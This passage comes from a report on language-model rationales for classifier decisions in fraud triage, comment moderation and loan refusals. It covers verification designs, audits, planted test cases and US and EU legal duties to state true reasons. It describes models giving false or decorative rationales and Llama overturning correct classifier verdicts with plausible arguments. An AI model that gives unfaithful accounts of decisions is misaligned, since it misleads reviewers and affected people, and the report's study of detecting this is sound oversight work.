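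The drawback is that the analyst starts such a case without a lead. The bank should count these messages. If they became common, ten features might be too few, or the threshold might be too low.

### Fixed templates or free prose

An operator can avoid most writing errors by not using a language model for the reasons. For the newspaper's comment that scored 0.58, a fixed template could produce this:

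- Raised the score: account is 2 days old (+0.31); 3 complaints from readers (+0.20)
- Lowered the score: no listed slur (−0.03)

The template copies the numbers and can't add a motive. At OCBC, it could also state the combined contribution of the 270 features that the prompt leaves out. A mistake in the template's phrase for a feature would affect every case with that feature, but staff could correct all of them at once. Most of the work is writing clear phrases for 280 features. Many of the features repeat the same calculation over different periods, so one phrase could cover several.

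Free prose has advantages. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding generated text to charts of attributions and similar explanations raised people's perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which general readers found prose more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Their measured understanding of the model also tended to improve greatly.

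But these studies, like OCBC's analysts, compared prose with charts or raw attributions. A template also turns numbers into sentences, so it might give much of the same benefit. In the question-answering experiment described earlier, a template helped a reader predict the model's answers more than a fluent rewrite did. User satisfaction is a poor way to choose between the two, because *Quality Without Usefulness* cites work in which users were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with useful ones.

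A template is the safer default for presenting the classifier's reasons. A language model could still summarise a long comment thread or a customer's transactions, as long as the screen labels the summary as a description of the case.

### What the reviewer sees first

The reviewer can record a provisional verdict before the software shows her the rationale. This is meant to keep the rationale from settling the matter too early. Asking people to think first reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment, though it didn't remove it. *Quality Without Usefulness* also cites a study in which people given LIME or SHAP explanations were less accurate than people who saw only the raw data. The provisional verdict isn't fully independent, because the reviewer knows the classifier has escalated the case.

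If each first verdict took two minutes, OCBC's three analysts would together spend a little over three hours a week on them. A newspaper moderator with 30 seconds per comment wouldn't have two minutes for each one, so the newspaper might ask for first verdicts on only one comment in twenty.

Rejecting a rationale should be no more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they accepted more wrong suggestions as a result. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, unlike the higher payments in the maze studies. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

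A fraud analyst could face a similar imbalance. OCBC's evaluators scored whether the red flags could go into an analyst's write-up without rewording. Such text saves her effort when she confirms an alert, but she has to write her own reasons when she rejects one. The bank could provide a ready-made draft for rejections too. It could also let her mark a rationale as false with one click and leave someone else to work out the right reason.

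The screen can link each sentence to the feature it describes and show that feature's value and SHAP contribution. The analyst can then quickly see whether a "relatively low total transaction value" lowered the score.

Reviewers should see evidence against the flag beside the evidence for it, to counter the slant of a prompt that asks only for red flags. This gives them more to read, and in the fact-checking study, arguments for both sides made people less accurate when the AI was right. But that study used two persuasive texts written by ChatGPT, and a list of measured contributions may not have the same effect.

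### Required citations and counterfactual checks

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) combines several of these measures in a design for sorting money-laundering alerts. Software first collects evidence about an alert, including bank policy, customer records, transactions and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. The model has to cite an item in every paragraph and list supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence.

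A program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If either check fails, the language model gets a specific correction and tries again. Two counterfactual checks follow. The first makes a small, plausible change to the alert, such as removing a suspicious transfer, that should reverse the recommendation if the stated reason mattered. The second removes a cited item and reruns the language model to see whether the verdict and rationale change, in order to detect "decorative citations", which look relevant but had no influence.

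Torres and colleagues tested the design on synthetic alerts:

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With counterfactual checks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that refer to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose details appear in the cited item | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Correct response when a key item is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Wrong numbers or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
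| Invented policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| F1 for escalation | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Retrieval did the most to make the citations real. The counterfactual checks mattered more for whether the cited evidence had influenced the verdict, but even with them the language model failed to respond correctly about a quarter of the time. A citation can therefore pass every automatic check even though the evidence it cites had no influence on the verdict.

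Good citations also didn't mean the verdict was right. Precision for escalation was 0.53, so 47 of every 100 alerts the full system escalated were not suspicious. An investigator would have received a well-referenced case against each of these customers, which is a strong reason to show the contradicting evidence too.

The results come from simulated customers, and no investigators took part, so they don't show whether people would catch more errors with this design. A bank would have to rerun the classifier after each change to test an explanation of the original alert rather than one of the language model's recommendation. The extra model calls also take time, and Torres and colleagues suggest limiting the full process to the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts, with one or two counterfactuals each.

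*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* tested a simpler design on 60 synthetic payments, half of them fraudulent, with classifier scores mostly in the uncertain range. Llama 3.3 70B could look up the payment, its score with the five largest SHAP values, the accounts' other transfers, and the distance to labelled past cases. It classified 39 payments correctly. Using the classifier score alone, and treating 0.5 or above as fraud, would have classified 43 correctly.

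Llama reversed the classifier's decision eight times, and six of those reversals were errors. Each came with a coherent rationale. In one case, a fraudulent payment went to an account that had received money from nine different people, and the classifier gave it a score of 0.677. Llama called that score "the strongest piece of evidence" but cleared the payment because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one.

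Checking citations wouldn't have caught this, because the cited distances were real. But the system had stored every lookup and rationale, and reading them together showed that Llama had used the same argument in all eight disagreements. A reviewer who saw only one of these cases could easily have missed the pattern.

The study proposes sending a case to a person when Llama disagrees with the classifier and the classifier's score is at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. This rule selected two cases, both of which Llama got wrong, and missed the other 19 of Llama's 21 errors. Sending all eight disagreements to a person would have caught six errors and required only six more reviews. Llama and the classifier made the same mistake in the remaining 15 cases, so comparing their verdicts could not have revealed those errors.

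### Random audits

Some false rationales will get past all these measures, and an audit estimates how many. An auditor draws rationales at random and tests each one against the classifier. If she finds no errors among n rationales, the highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an auditor checks 300 rationales and finds none false, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. If 1% of all rationales were false, there would be about a 5% chance of drawing 300 without finding one. At ten a week, the audit would take 30 weeks. For n rationales with no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so 60 rationales, or six weeks' work, would give a limit of about 5%. If the auditor found one error among the 300, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

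The calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that the auditor recognises every error. If the bank changed the language model in week 15, the earlier results would not count towards the new model's limit. If the auditor caught only 80% of false rationales, 300 clean results would put the rate below about 1.2%, not 1%.

A low average error rate can also hide a high rate among the people for whom errors matter most. At OCBC's yield, about 33 of 300 randomly chosen alerts would be ones that analysts had rejected. Even if all 33 rationales were free of errors, the error rate for rejected alerts could still be almost 9%. The bank should therefore audit these alerts separately and more heavily, because at 33 a month it would take nine months to collect 300.

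Zhang and colleagues say OCBC's periodic expert reviews also look for discriminatory framing and inappropriate language, which comparing the explanation with the SHAP table would miss. But an expert who doesn't check the attributions is only rating how plausible the text is.

### Planted cases

An audit measures how many rationales are false, but not how many of those the reviewers catch. To measure this, the operator can secretly add cases with known answers to the queue. Two kinds are useful:

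- a planted false alarm, which is a harmless case that the classifier scored highly, with a rationale written in the usual way
- a swapped explanation, which is a genuine case with a rationale from a similar case, or with one direction reversed

A reviewer catches a mistaken escalation by releasing the case. When the explanation is false, the reviewer may still be right to confirm the escalation, so the review screen has to ask separately whether the explanation matches the evidence.

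Suppose OCBC planted 40 false alarms and its analysts caught 24. The catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. If the analysts also caught 60% of real false alarms, the 33 they reject each month would be out of 55, and they would wrongly confirm the other 22 innocent customers as mules. Using the ends of the interval gives a range of about 12 to 40 customers, which is imprecise, but OCBC could not estimate the number at all from the yield alone.

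Planted cases have to be as hard as real ones. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled quotations from community conversations by theme, some of them with a language model's suggestions. Each person's 20 or so quotations included two check questions with obvious answers. People failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. Yet the suggestions clearly changed how people labelled the other quotations. An operator that planted only obvious false alarms could wrongly conclude that its reviewers were judging independently.

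Each planted case also takes as long to review as a real one. Adding ten a month would raise the share of false alarms in OCBC's queue from 11% to about 14%, which shouldn't change analysts' habits much, but collecting 40 results would then take four months. The bank should tell analysts it runs such tests, and its software must prevent verdicts on planted cases from freezing accounts or entering the yield and training data.

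### Cases that the classifier never flagged

Audits of rationales leave out every case that the classifier let through, since these have no explanation to inspect. For example, the auditor who read 700 truthful rationales about threats would have to read a sample of published comments to find the threats from old accounts that the classifier had missed.

Platforms already use samples to check their classifiers. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of Facebook's moderation queues, describes having people label a sample of the content that classifiers had identified. The newspaper would also have to sample content that its classifier had passed.

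A purely random sample finds little when violations are rare. If one in every 1,000 unflagged customers were a mule, a bank that investigated 300 of them would have only a 26% chance of finding one. It would do better to take most of the sample from customers who scored just below the threshold, and some from those who scored very low, in case the classifier gives some mules very low scores. As long as the bank records each customer's chance of selection, it can still estimate the total number of missed mules.

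### When verdicts become training data

A false rationale can affect later cases. Suppose the newspaper runs classifier F, which gives "The Methodists are holding a jumble sale on Saturday" a score of 0.62. The moderator reads in the rationale that the comment "singles out a religious group" and removes it. Her verdict becomes a "harassment" label in the next training set. If several such labels raised the weight of the group name from 2.5 to 3, the same announcement would score 0.73. If the newspaper escalates only scores between 0.35 and 0.65, it would then hide the announcement automatically, and no moderator would see the mistake.

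Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones because random errors partly cancel out in training, while the classifier learns a repeated error, such as one about the Methodists, as a rule. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who reviewed suggested labels made more systematic errors than people who worked alone.

The same labels can also hide the problem. Schroeder and colleagues found that language models scored significantly higher against labels from people who had seen the models' suggestions than against labels from people who hadn't, because the suggestions had moved the labels towards the models' answers. Similarly, if OCBC tested a new classifier on verdicts that rationales had influenced, its measured precision could rise without any real improvement. Schroeder's experiment used suggested labels for a subjective task, so it doesn't show how large the effect of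 rationales would be at a bank.

Schroeder and colleagues could detect the shift because they had a control group without suggestions. OCBC could withhold the rationale for one randomly chosen alert in ten and compare how often analysts confirm alerts with and without it. About 30 alerts a month would then have no rationale, so detecting anything but a large difference would take several months. Analysts would also have to sort those alerts without the help they value.

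The operator should record the reviewer's verdict, the exact text and attributions she saw, the versions of both models, and any first verdict she gave. If OCBC later discovered that a version of its prompt had led the model to reverse the ratio of credits to debits, it could find every verdict that followed such a rationale and have those cases reviewed again before retraining. It could also train on first verdicts or police seizure orders, which don't depend on the rationale. Without the record, a verdict influenced by a false rationale would look the same in the training data as one that an analyst had reached from the evidence.

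## What must the reasons given to affected people contain by law?

A false reason in a reviewer's notes can lead to a wrong decision. If the operator repeats that reason in a letter to the affected person, the letter may also break the law, because the EU and the US give people a right to reasons for some decisions that go against them. US credit rules require the true reason, and so does EU data protection law as the EU's highest court interprets it. EU rules on online platforms and AI systems are less explicit, but a fluent explanation that misstates the decision would probably not satisfy them either.

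### A refusal letter with the wrong reason

In one example from the Antwerp study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the classifier gave a loan applicant a 70% chance of being a bad risk. The explanation generated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the length of the loan as the strongest factor against the applicant, who wanted 48 months to repay, compared with an average of about 18 for approved borrowers. A low checking account balance came second, while the applicant's credit history counted in favour of approval.

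Suppose a lender refuses a similar application today, and a less reliable model writes, "We refused your loan because of your credit history." The applicant might spend a year repairing a credit record that was already helping her, when she should have asked for a shorter loan. Some models in the study made this kind of mistake.

### Credit refusals in the US

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the rules for refusal notices in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses the loan, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't simply write that she didn't meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

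Under the bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The false letter fails even though the lender did score credit history, because credit history wasn't a principal reason for the refusal. The letter also omits a factor that was a principal reason, which the commentary forbids.

A much shorter letter listing only "length of loan" and "checking account balance" would comply. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why either factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. A fixed template can meet this standard without a language model.

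The commentary accepts several ways to pick the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. With invented points for the example, the two methods give:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall, just passed | Shortfall, all applicants |
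|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of loan | 5 | 25 | 12 | 20 | 7 |
| Checking account | 10 | 18 | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| Credit history | 30 | 22 | 20 | None | None |

The comparison group changes which factor ranks first, as it can with SHAP. The rule allows that difference, but neither method would give credit history as a reason.

Under an appendix to Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender that uses a checklist of common reasons can't just tick the closest one if it wasn't the factor the lender used. An explanation model makes much the same mistake when it gives a familiar banking reason instead of the actual one.

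The false reason could also come from the factors behind the applicant's credit score. When a lender uses a credit score in a refusal, another US law requires it to disclose the score and up to four or five key factors that lowered it. Under the CFPB's commentary, listing these factors doesn't satisfy the duty to explain the refusal. If the lender put them in the prompt, the explanation model might give a factor that did lower the credit score as the reason for refusing the loan.

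The commentary also says that if an escalated application, one whose score falls in a "gray band", is refused after a further assessment, the lender must give reasons from both stages. A lender that escalates uncertain scores therefore can't send only the second stage's reasons, even if they are accurate. The commentary seems to be written for second assessments made by a person, so it is less clear how the rule applies when a generative model makes them.

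#### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB had published two circulars, or guidance documents, on applying these duties to complex models. Circular 2022-03, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, stated that lenders using AI or machine learning in any part of a credit decision still had to give applicants the required reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) covered the proper use of the sample forms and repeated that reasons must be specific.

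Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Venable's note, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final".

The duty to give accurate reasons didn't depend on the circulars, because it is in the regulation and its commentary. The CFPB did amend Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes:

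- removing provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group even without intent
- narrowing the ban on discouraging people from applying
- restricting some credit programmes for disadvantaged groups

None of these changes the content of refusal notices.

### The EU right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

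The agency sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing, and said it had given equal weight to certain data about her. But according to the Vienna court hearing her case, the actual profiling had found her not creditworthy. The court asked whether the GDPR lets people verify such information, since otherwise a company could provide false information.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If the real profiling had produced a different result from the one Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, the agency had to explain the difference. The case didn't concern text written by a language model, but the same requirement would rule out the letter that cites credit history, because it describes a decision the lender's classifier didn't make.

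A fully accurate explanation can also fail if the applicant can't understand it. The CJEU ruled out sending only a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A table of SHAP values with no explanation might fail for the same reason. The company must still explain its decision when the model is complicated.

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could work this out by scoring the application again with an 18-month term. In the Antwerp study, the classifier refused applicants whose predicted risk was above 25%, so a shorter loan might have lowered the risk from 70% without changing the outcome. The letter should then also say that the lender would still have refused the shorter loan, or the applicant will expect approval when she reapplies.

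CK might still be unable to check the explanation herself. An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU didn't adopt that list. If a company claims the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This could work well for generated reasons, because an official with access to the classifier could rescore the case.

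#### When a person signs off the decision

This GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not cover an escalated case that a person decides. However, employee involvement alone does not settle whether the right applies. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 CJEU ruling about the credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract.

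A lender whose staff approve nearly every refusal the score suggests may therefore still owe this explanation. It has a better case for exemption if its staff investigate each application and often reach a different result.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act doesn't have the same limit. Van den Bulck and colleagues describe it as covering decisions based on a high-risk system's output, and they list credit scoring, education and employment as high-risk uses. The affected person can obtain a "clear and meaningful explanation of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. For an escalated loan application, the lender would have to explain both what the score contributed and what the reviewer decided.

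That wording doesn't mention accuracy, but a letter that gave credit history as the reason would get a main element of the decision wrong, so it probably wouldn't be a meaningful explanation. The EU revised its timetable for high-risk systems in 2026, so a lender needs to confirm when Article 86 applies to its system.

### Removed comments

The EU's Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which store content that users provide. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 17, which requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when a service restricts content as illegal or against its terms. Removing a comment and making it less visible both count. According to an online summary, *Article 17*, the statement must include:

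- what the service did and why
- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated decision-making
- the law or the term that the content broke
- how the user can challenge the decision

Sekwenz and colleagues cite work on using language models to generate statements of reasons, and note that the largest platforms face fines of up to 6% of global annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, concerned a different kind of misleading information, the blue checkmark on "verified" accounts.

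The duty applies whether or not a decision is escalated. If Article 17 covers the newspaper's comment section, the newspaper must give a statement of reasons even for comments its software hides without escalating.

Now suppose the newspaper uses a single threshold of 0.5, and its software automatically removes "People like you should be run out of this town." The notice tells the writer that the comment threatened another reader. This reason is clear, specific and true of the comment, but it misstates the facts relied on, because the classifier relied on a new account and three complaints. An accurate notice would cite the new account and the complaints, neither of which breaks the newspaper's harassment rule, so the writer could successfully contest those reasons even though the comment deserved removal.

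If a moderator reads the comment, finds the threat and removes the comment for that reason, the generated sentence that falsely explained the classifier's score becomes a true reason for the removal. The notice should still disclose that software flagged the comment. This reading of Article 17 works only if the moderator judged the comment herself. If she approved the generated text without checking it, the newspaper would have trouble claiming that the reason was hers. US lenders have less leeway because, in the gray band, they must also report the reasons behind the score.

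### Notes for reviewers and letters to customers

These laws regulate what the operator tells the affected person. A rationale that only a moderator or fraud analyst sees doesn't have to meet the same requirements, and it can include a suspicion that the analyst hasn't yet investigated. OCBC's rationales are of this kind. The bank is also in Singapore, so the EU and US rules wouldn't generally apply to its customers there.

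But a note can determine the reasons given in the letter. Suppose the explanation model's note describes an applicant's credit history as poor, and the loan officer refuses the loan because of it. Regulation B requires the stated reasons for a person's decision to reflect what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. If she looked at the credit history and misjudged it under the note's influence, a letter citing credit history would accurately report her reason, but the refusal would still rest on a mistake that began with the explanation model. The letter should also include the loan term if the score contributed to the refusal.

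The applicant may also get to see more than the letter. The CJEU treated the credit profile the agency had created about CK as within her right of access. The court didn't discuss reviewers' notes, but an EU lender would be unwise to assume a stored rationale about an applicant will stay private. It is safer to build the letter from the recorded attributions and the reviewer's own reasons than from the note.

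### Giving no usable reason

An operator can avoid giving false reasons by giving hardly any, but then the affected person has nothing to answer. The Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta funds to review some of its moderation decisions, ruled on a banned account in June 2026. It upheld the ban because the account contained severe threats of violence, but said it had "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts more widely. WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore broadcaster, reports that this was the Board's first case about a disabled account.

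The Board recommended that Meta tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is and whether automated systems played a role, and let them track their appeals. These recommendations are close to the requirements of Article 17, but as WMAR-2 News reports them, they don't include the facts behind the decision.

The missing facts matter to people like Mackenzie Blake, a student who sometimes works at a preschool. Meta disabled her Instagram account over an alleged breach of its child exploitation rules. She told WMAR-2 News that Meta cited privacy and security and wouldn't give details. She knew the general accusation, but not which post or message had led to it. Blake got her account back after the broadcaster contacted Meta.

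*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar case in the EU. Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. Meta's spokesman said its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff. That figure measures the accuracy of decisions, so it doesn't show whether a wrongly banned user gets a reason she can contest.

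An explanation model could easily write a specific paragraph for every ban. But if it had only the account and the label, it might cite an innocent message that played no part in the decision, and Blake could have spent her appeal defending that message. A list of the posts the system relied on would have been more useful to her, even without generated text.
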